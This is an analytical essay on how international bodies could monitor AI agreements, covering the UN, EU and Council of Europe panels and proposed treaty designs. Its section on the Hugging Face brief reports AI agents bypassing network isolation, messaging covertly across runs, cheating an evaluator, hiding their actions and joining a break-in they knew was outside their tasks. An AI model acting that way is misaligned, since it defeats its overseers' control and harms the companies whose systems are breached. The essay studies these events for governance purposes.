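A week after the panel's first report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the report had not shown the panel to be independent. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so they were not attacking the idea. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but objected that outsiders could not check for it.

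They pointed out that the report named donors without giving amounts or conditions, and that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. They also argued that forty experts from different disciplines must have disagreed about something, but the report presented a broad consensus without showing where they differed. The report warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

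The co-chairs had addressed some of these points in June, before the critique appeared, when the EU asked at the General Assembly how the panel managed conflicts of interest. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who is the other co-chair, listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality rules, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. Bengio said that every member could read the finished report and record a disagreement at the end of it. No member recorded one, and no single member could block the report.

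These rules are sensible, but most are applied in private. They may stop a company from reading a draft, but an outsider can't tell whether a member employed by a technology firm helped write about that firm. The sign-off rule also has a limited effect on what readers see. Ressa told the Assembly that reaching agreement among 40 scientists pulls a report towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Members who have negotiated a sentence down to something they can accept have little reason to record a dissent.

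The critics had also asked whether governments could filter the panel's work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in a September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings.

Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel publish its methods, meeting summaries, disagreements and members' interests, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on when members must step aside. They asked governments to pool their donations and to separate the secretariat from the UN's digital office. Publishing members' interests would cost the least of these changes. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' interests in a searchable database, although the IPCC keeps its members' disclosures confidential.

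### The Hugging Face brief

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, was a better test of its abilities because it dealt with a single event at a single company. Between May and July, without a human directing the individual steps, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

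The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI itself chose the subject of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* and published it within about ten weeks of the attack. According to the publication's page, the panel drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, which evaluates frontier models. The panel had no power to question OpenAI's staff or obtain its records, so what it could learn depended largely on what OpenAI had agreed to show METR.

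Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, working under contract, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board of their own. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice. The second time was to give them a fuller set of transcripts, after they had described the gaps in their data.

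But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It restricted the period to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training. It also excluded the later break-in to its own infrastructure, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. On these subjects, the UN panel probably had to rely mainly on what OpenAI told it.

OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It let the investigators publish 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report. They paraphrased some of the rest, and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. There was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

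A treaty monitor would need better terms in at least two respects. It should choose which dates to examine, since a government that chose them could leave out an undeclared training run. It should also be able to tell the parties, in confidence if necessary, what it had removed from the public version and why.

### Did the panel blame the right thing?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that developers' current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, disregard safety rules they have understood and hide what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of human control is, and it made no recommendations.

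Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that this let the company off too lightly. In their view, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would have preferred the panel to focus on OpenAI's legal liability, and they objected to describing agents as if they had motives. The panel had discussed liability but thought it would be hard to apply to advanced AI, both because of questions about causation and reasonable care and because losses could be too large for one firm to pay.

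METR's evidence partly supports each side. Many of the agents that cheated had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they found one another through a shared software tool that did not isolate its users. Those were human failures, but the transcripts also show agents joining the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Better isolation would have stopped this attack but would not have removed that tendency. The panel's brief also covered the company's part. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage listing failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

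The critics are right that governments need to know who was responsible before they can impose a penalty. But a scientific panel with no mandate to rule on conduct is poorly suited to tell them, and it might lose access to companies if it tried. That is a reason to give the job to a separate compliance monitor.

### What governments did with the brief

UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued a statement of support on the day the brief came out and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, dpa-AFX reported. The panel cannot be credited with the Norwegian and Finnish call for an international institution, which came out the same day, so its signatories must have settled their position before the brief appeared. Nor can it be credited with the demands for action on the incident from members of the US Congress, who had spoken earlier, according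 to the AI Safety Newsletter, in response to OpenAI's disclosures.

No government has to respond to the panel's brief. The panel's findings should feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. The Dialogue is eight months after publication and has no power to regulate.

The co-chairs defend this arrangement. At a press conference in July, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its ability to present evidence, according to a UN transcript. Asked what the panel could do if governments and companies ignored it, Ressa said, speaking for herself, that it would then be up to citizens. Bengio gave a good reason to keep recommendations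 out of a scientific report, but it isn't a reason to excuse governments from replying to the evidence, which they could do without the panel recommending anything.

### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The EU AI Act gives its own panel of scientists a stronger position. The European Commission selects the experts, who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. They can send the Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for its developer. The alert must identify a contact at the company and set out the facts and the experts' reasons.

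The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ultimately order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses to provide information or access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information its experts need for their own work, whereas the UN panel has no such way to obtain OpenAI's records.

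However, the Commission does not have to act on an alert, whereas the Montreal Protocol's committee must at least consider a case that the secretariat refers to it. The AI Act could have required the Commission to give the panel a reasoned answer by a deadline, as US labour law requires of officials. An AI treaty that borrowed the alert should add such a duty. The Act also applies less clearly to models that a company uses only internally, because its duties mainly concern models on the EU market. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI model.

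The EU's rules on conflicts of interest are much stricter than the UN's. Its experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which appears to exclude employees of the large technology firms. Each expert must also publish a declaration of interests. These rules leave the EU with fewer candidates who have recently worked on frontier models.

The EU panel is a flawed model for an international monitor because one side appoints and pays for it, as with the American board that monitors Mexico's labour reform. Companies that want to sell in the EU have to accept this arrangement, but the United States and China would not have to.

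### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and binds the states that ratify it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

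Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. The Conference consists of the parties' own representatives. It can recommend how to interpret or apply the convention, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must also have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and has the powers, expertise and money to do so.

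The requirement for a domestic body is worth copying, since Peru's treatment of its advisory groups showed what a government can do when a treaty does not require them to be independent. The international mechanism is weak because State A would describe its own conduct and other governments would discuss the description, without inspectors or a standing committee of experts to test it. The convention also does not cover national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security, so a military training run would not appear in the report.

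### Two sets of consent

Evaluators who want access to a model before its release need permission from the developer, and sometimes from the developer's government as well. The United States blocked American labs from giving early access to their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had no treaty right to this access, so Britain could only request it. Washington lifted the block in October 2026.

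The US government can also interrupt access for others. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Tucker and colleagues note that the suspension lasted 18 days and that officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion. A government may have good security reasons for such an order, but an AI monitor that relied on agreements with companies could lose its access overnight, even if the companies were still willing to help.

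An AI agreement would therefore need to require developers to cooperate with the monitor and bar each party from obstructing its developers' cooperation. It should also cover security emergencies, perhaps by letting a state delay access for a few days if it tells the monitor why and preserves the records.

If companies consent, private evaluators can see more than any of the public panels. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. The four companies' cooperation shows that deep access is technically and commercially possible, but a company with something to hide might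 still refuse it.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can see | Who pays | What must follow its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Existing research and what others share | The UN and voluntary donors | Presentation of the annual report at the Global Dialogue |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Information the Commission requests for it | The EU | Nothing fixed; the Commission may investigate |
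| Council of Europe's Conference of the Parties | Each party sends representatives | Parties' own reports | The Council of Europe and non-member parties | Nothing fixed; it may make recommendations |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The British government | Models that labs agree to share, if their government allows it | The British government | Nothing binding on the labs |
| METR, in the OpenAI investigation | OpenAI invited it | Transcripts and messages within OpenAI's limits | No fee from OpenAI, but free use of its models | Nothing |

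### Evaluators and developers' money

METR's policy is to refuse payment from developers for independent assessments like this one. It did accept free credits to run experiments on OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Credits are safer than a fee, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them and needs access to the models anyway. But they still make a large investigation depend on the company's generosity. OpenAI also allowed the investigators to run queries at an unusually high rate, which they needed to analyse so many transcripts in time.

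An evaluator that refuses a fee is still under pressure, because a company it embarrasses may not invite it back. METR's investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. In the earlier model of a monitor that weighs honesty against its losses, refusing the fee removes one loss but not the loss of future access. Only a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw would remove that.

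By contrast, the White House accord of September 2026 relies on auditors whom the AI companies pay. Their audits can still have value if, as in Gujarat's reformed system, the companies pay a fixed price and cannot choose their auditors, and if a second team repeats some of the checks.

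## Proposed monitoring bodies for AI agreements

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the White House accord did not go far enough. In an open letter on 13 October 2026, they called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, CNA reported. Containment means keeping a model inside its test environment. Developers would at first have to cut frontier models off from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists want to become public eventually.

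Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. The signatories partly agree. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they described some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A registry would be useful on either view because it would show how often poor isolation was to blame. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

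The press accounts of the letter don't specify who would appoint the body, who would pay for it or whether its staff could enter a laboratory. Three older proposals for AI, and one for a pandemic treaty, include more of these details.

### A ban run by Washington and Beijing

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American group wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone can build it safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will to sign such a treaty today.

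The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared.

An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the register of chips, review training runs and receive reports from whistleblowers. Other countries would accept the same limits but have no vote on the Council. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's head for a four-year term, renewable once. Neither government alone could dismiss the head, but either could block a second term, as the United States did with a judge at the WTO.

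American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before a run that needs approval could start. The developer would have to show the Technical Body all its training code and data, but inspectors could not take any of it away.

The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort, built on its own intelligence services. The Technical Body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered, so neither would have to rely on the body's summary of the evidence.

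This rule conflicts with the draft's otherwise very strong protection for whistleblowers. That protection covers employees, contractors, officials and their families, cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop them from reporting, and has the parties offer them asylum. Retaliation would be a breach, and the Technical Body would have to protect their identities. But if a Chinese engineer reported a hidden Chinese data centre, the no-filter rule would send the report to Beijing. Removing the engineer's name would not help much if only a dozen people knew about the site. For the same reason, Japan might withhold intelligence about China from the Technical Body. The draft doesn't specify which rule takes priority. Negotiators could fix this by withholding such reports from the government they accuse.

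Any party could raise a concern about another. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the Council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A party with credible evidence could take such actions itself as a last resort, and the Council would review them. Parties would promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions.

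A party could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The other parties could still act against it after it left. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties, and acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They also outline a gradual route to the agreement. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, then set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel the two governments have announced resembles part of the second stage.

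### Certifying regulators, or cutting off chips

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. They wanted to keep international inspectors out of the leading laboratories, where they might learn secrets that other countries could use. The organisation would check whether a country had adopted the agreed standards in law and whether its regulator could enforce them. The standards could require national licences for the largest models, the companies that train them and big data centres. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

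The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the American regulator finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. Under the AI version, certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries.

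Governments often leave others to bear the cost of punishing a violation. Trager and colleagues suggest making trade bans a condition of certification, so that each country would have to write them into its own law. A ban would then apply unless governments acted to avoid it. They acknowledge that the departure of one large market could set off a series of others.

The proposal leaves open whether the organisation would be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. Its board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. The proposal sets no rule for funding the organisation.

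Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers an agency that monitors companies and data centres directly, and would build it in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the next frontier models.
2. The institutes share information and agree on testing methods.
3. Governments turn these methods into common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to check compliance, mostly from published documents and by remote monitoring.
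5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Inspections come last because governments resist them. The IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Belfield would limit AI inspectors to the largest sites, where they might check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Countries that failed to comply could no longer import advanced chips. The import ban would hurt quickly because developers need each new generation of chips to stay competitive.

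Belfield thought that US allies would probably form the agency without China, because of general hostility, existing chip export controls and fears of espionage. But the first two phases depend on access to American models, which even allies can lose, as Britain's institute did for a time. Belfield also did not specify who would appoint the agency's leaders, approve its budget or control the trigger.

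### The pandemic committee

A proposal for a pandemic treaty deals with many of the practical questions that the AI drafts skip. *Independent Monitoring for the Pandemic Accord* (2023), by Spark Street Advisors and the UN University's global health institute (UNU-IIGH), contains draft terms of reference for a committee that would check governments' reports. The paper draws on interviews with 54 experts and the rules of existing monitors.

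The committee would have 15 members. Each party could nominate one candidate. A group of the parties would elect the members by secret ballot, choosing half of them every three years. Members would serve one six-year term in a personal capacity. They could not work for a party's government or help review their own country, and their declarations of interest would be public.

These rules leave a gap in how members are replaced. If a member resigned or lost their independence, the government that nominated them would choose a replacement from its own country. The other governments would have six weeks to object, and at least half of them would have to do so to block the choice. A government could therefore press an awkward member to resign, then choose a friendlier one.

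The committee would report publicly every year on whether each government's account was on time, complete and accurate. It could check the account against reports from UN agencies and civil society, news coverage and confidential complaints. Members could visit a country only with its consent, and formal inquiry reports would stay confidential unless the government agreed to release them. If a government refused a visit meant to resolve doubts about its account, the committee would base its findings on other evidence. It could then take a case of non-compliance to the treaty's Conference of the Parties and to the World Health Assembly, which includes all members of the World Health Organization.

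The parties would pay for the committee through an existing pandemic fund, with at least two years' money committed in advance, but would still approve the budget every year. The committee's secretariat would be in the office of the World Health Organization's director-general, even though the proposal calls for a firewall between the committee and any institution that a negative report might embarrass. Members could accept an invitation that the secretariat had declined to fund if someone else paid, and the secretariat would encourage them, but not require them, to disclose who paid. In an AI agreement, a state could use this rule to pay for its own inspection.

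In 2023, the negotiators were already planning a weaker system, in which the Conference of the Parties would review governments' own reports. Spark Street Advisors and UNU-IIGH cited evidence that such reports are often late, missing or poor. The agreement that governments adopted in May 2025 relies on self-reporting and has no independent committee of this kind, even though the committee could not have entered a country without permission or punished anyone.

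### Where the proposals are silent

| Proposal | Appointment | Access | Publication | Trigger | Funding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter, from press accounts | Not stated | Independent oversight, without details | Incident registry, eventually public | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues' Technical Body | The Council (at first the US and China) | Declared sites; suspected sites within 24 hours if the Council agrees | Some test results, if its head thinks this may reduce the risk of extinction | Any party can raise a concern; the Council decides | Assessed contributions from Council members | Sanctions, loss of hardware, possibly force |
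| Trager and colleagues' organisation | Several options | Information from regulators; companies if their country asks | No rule for its audits | Not stated | Not stated | Loss of certification and trade |
| Belfield's agency | Not stated | Remote monitoring, later some inspections | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No advanced chips |
| Pandemic committee | A group of the parties elects individuals | Reports and outside sources; visits need consent | Yearly public reports | The committee, including after a complaint | The parties, with yearly approval | Referral to the parties |

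The AI proposals cover consequences in much more detail than funding. Only Scher and colleagues specify who would pay, and they leave the Council to decide each payer's share. This is understandable in early designs, but governments have used budgets to weaken monitors whose formal powers seemed secure.

### What a monitor could know

The value of these powers depends on what inspectors could find. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking what State A does with the chips it has declared and making sure it has no hidden ones. They describe six sources of evidence:

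- security features built into the chips, which could record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that help estimate how much computing took place
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could use the last three with relatively little preparation, but would not know how well they worked, because a loyal team could keep a secret. The technical methods could eventually give much firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

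Larger data centres are harder for a state to hide. Scher and colleagues think that those with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take just over a day.

A hidden site just too small for foreign intelligence to notice could therefore break the draft's limit before anyone inquired about it. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for much larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. To enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴, a monitor would have to find the chips before the run, because it would be unlikely to catch the run in progress.

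### Secrets, small numbers and old evidence

Inspectors need to see the code, data and training methods that a developer's rivals would most like to have. Trager and colleagues would reduce the risk of leaks by leaving inspections to each country's own regulator, but the international body would then learn only what that regulator told it. The body may also need secret information to write standards. If a laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the body would need to know in order to set a sensible threshold, but the laboratory's government would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

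Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read everything on site but take nothing away. This would protect large files better than ideas, which inspectors can remember. Belfield hopes for remote checks that use cryptography to confirm how chips are being used without revealing the content of the work. Companies may still object, as the American pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose trade secrets.

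The small number of developers makes monitoring easier. Belfield estimates that frontier regulation could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three firms, while the nuclear goods under export control each have between six and 59 manufacturers. But small numbers also make it harder for a monitoring body to be neutral. A council of two governments can't outvote either of them, and readers could easily guess which laboratory an anonymous report described.

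It is also hard to find inspectors without ties to the industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and suggest that only hundreds are critical to frontier work. The pandemic committee's rules bar members from accepting pay from "any state or non-state actor". Taken literally, that would exclude almost everyone with a job. An AI monitor could instead adapt the committee's rule on nationality and keep experts off cases involving a recent employer or a company whose shares they own.

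Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. In September 2024, Belfield expected the safety institutes to begin by testing GPT-5 and Claude 4, among other models. By June 2026, Anthropic was running Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A yearly report like the pandemic committee's could describe models that developers had already replaced.

Thresholds also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued despite their proposed ban on the relevant research, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not even have to report the run. Their draft lets the head of the Technical Body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so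 either government could restore the old threshold by withholding approval.

### When the accused party pays 40 per cent

Suppose State A pays 40 per cent of the monitoring body's budget. State B suspects that State A has carried out a large undeclared training run, but State A denies it.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only Council members pay dues, so State A would have to be on the Council. If the dispute were between the United States and China, State A would deny the accusation within five days and could veto State B's request to inspect the suspected site. State A could apparently also veto a ruling that it had broken the agreement. It could block the next budget too, so it would have little need to withhold its dues. State B could then turn to sanctions, the UN Security Council (where both countries have a veto) or force. State B's intelligence might be good enough to justify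 one of these to its leaders, but no inspector would have checked it.

The draft works much better against a smaller country. If the United States and China both wanted an inspection, that country would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Negotiators could subject the large members to similar treatment by letting an inspection go ahead unless a majority of a larger council, excluding the accused and the accuser, voted to stop it.

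The International AI Organization would instead assess whether State A's regulator had done its job. If the regulator could not account for a site's chips, the organisation could withdraw certification without proving how much computation took place there, which is an advantage when proof is difficult. But the organisation covers only civilian AI, so State A could avoid the assessment by saying the site belonged to its armed forces.

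If State A lost its certification, other countries' laws would cut off trade with it, even if it had stopped paying the organisation. This would hurt those countries too. If State A were the United States, a ban on imports made with American AI would affect a very wide range of products, so governments would be under heavy pressure to keep certifying it. The threat of losing 40 per cent of the organisation's budget would add to that pressure.

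Belfield's agency would have trouble dealing with either of the most likely suspects, China and the United States. If State A were China, it would probably not be a member, so it would pay nothing and admit no inspectors. If State A were the United States, the other members would have to deny it advanced chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in making those chips, but they joined the existing export controls partly because of their ties to the United States, so they seem very unlikely to cut off its supply.

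The scientists' registry would probably record nothing, because a training run that stayed contained would not be a security incident. If a model from the run later escaped and broke into someone else's systems, the registry's entry on the break-in might be the first public sign that the model existed.

A committee like the one in the pandemic proposal would compare State A's declarations with satellite images, electricity records and any employee complaints. State A would refuse its request to visit, but the committee could still decide from the available evidence that the declarations were inaccurate, and publish that conclusion. No member from State A would take part in the decision, and State A could not veto it. Without a visit, however, the committee might be able to say only that the declarations were incomplete.

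State A could then stop paying. Two years of committed funds would help only if State A had already paid its share, so an AI agreement that copied this rule should collect the money in advance. Even with secure funding, the committee could only refer the matter to the other parties, who would have to decide how to respond.

### Would Washington and Beijing trust a shared body?

Neither government is likely to rely on someone else's inspectors for its security. Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on their own analysis, so they designed the two verification efforts to be separate. A sceptic could fairly ask why anyone should then pay for a shared body.

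One reason for a shared body is that most parties have no comparable intelligence service and would have to take one government's word against the other's. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find national intelligence harder to verify than other evidence. A shared body could check an accusation on site. This would also protect State A, because State B could not expect others to punish State A over a claim that inspectors had checked and found to be wrong.

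A shared monitoring body can use national intelligence, as the IAEA has done. After the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider intelligence from governments, but kept its own ability to judge whether it was true. Only a few staff had access to it, and the agency punished leaks. Trager and colleagues cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who argue that these precautions led governments to share more. Trager and colleagues still expect states with frontier developers to hold back some of what they know.

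An AI monitor could serve the other parties in this way only if they could see its results. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China access to everything the Technical Body knows, while a smaller country that raises a concern is entitled only to "appropriate information" from the Council. If the two governments disagreed about an inspection, other countries could be left with two conflicting accounts of the same site. Giving every party the right to read the inspectors' conclusions, but not the code and data behind them, would avoid that and still protect the developers' secrets.
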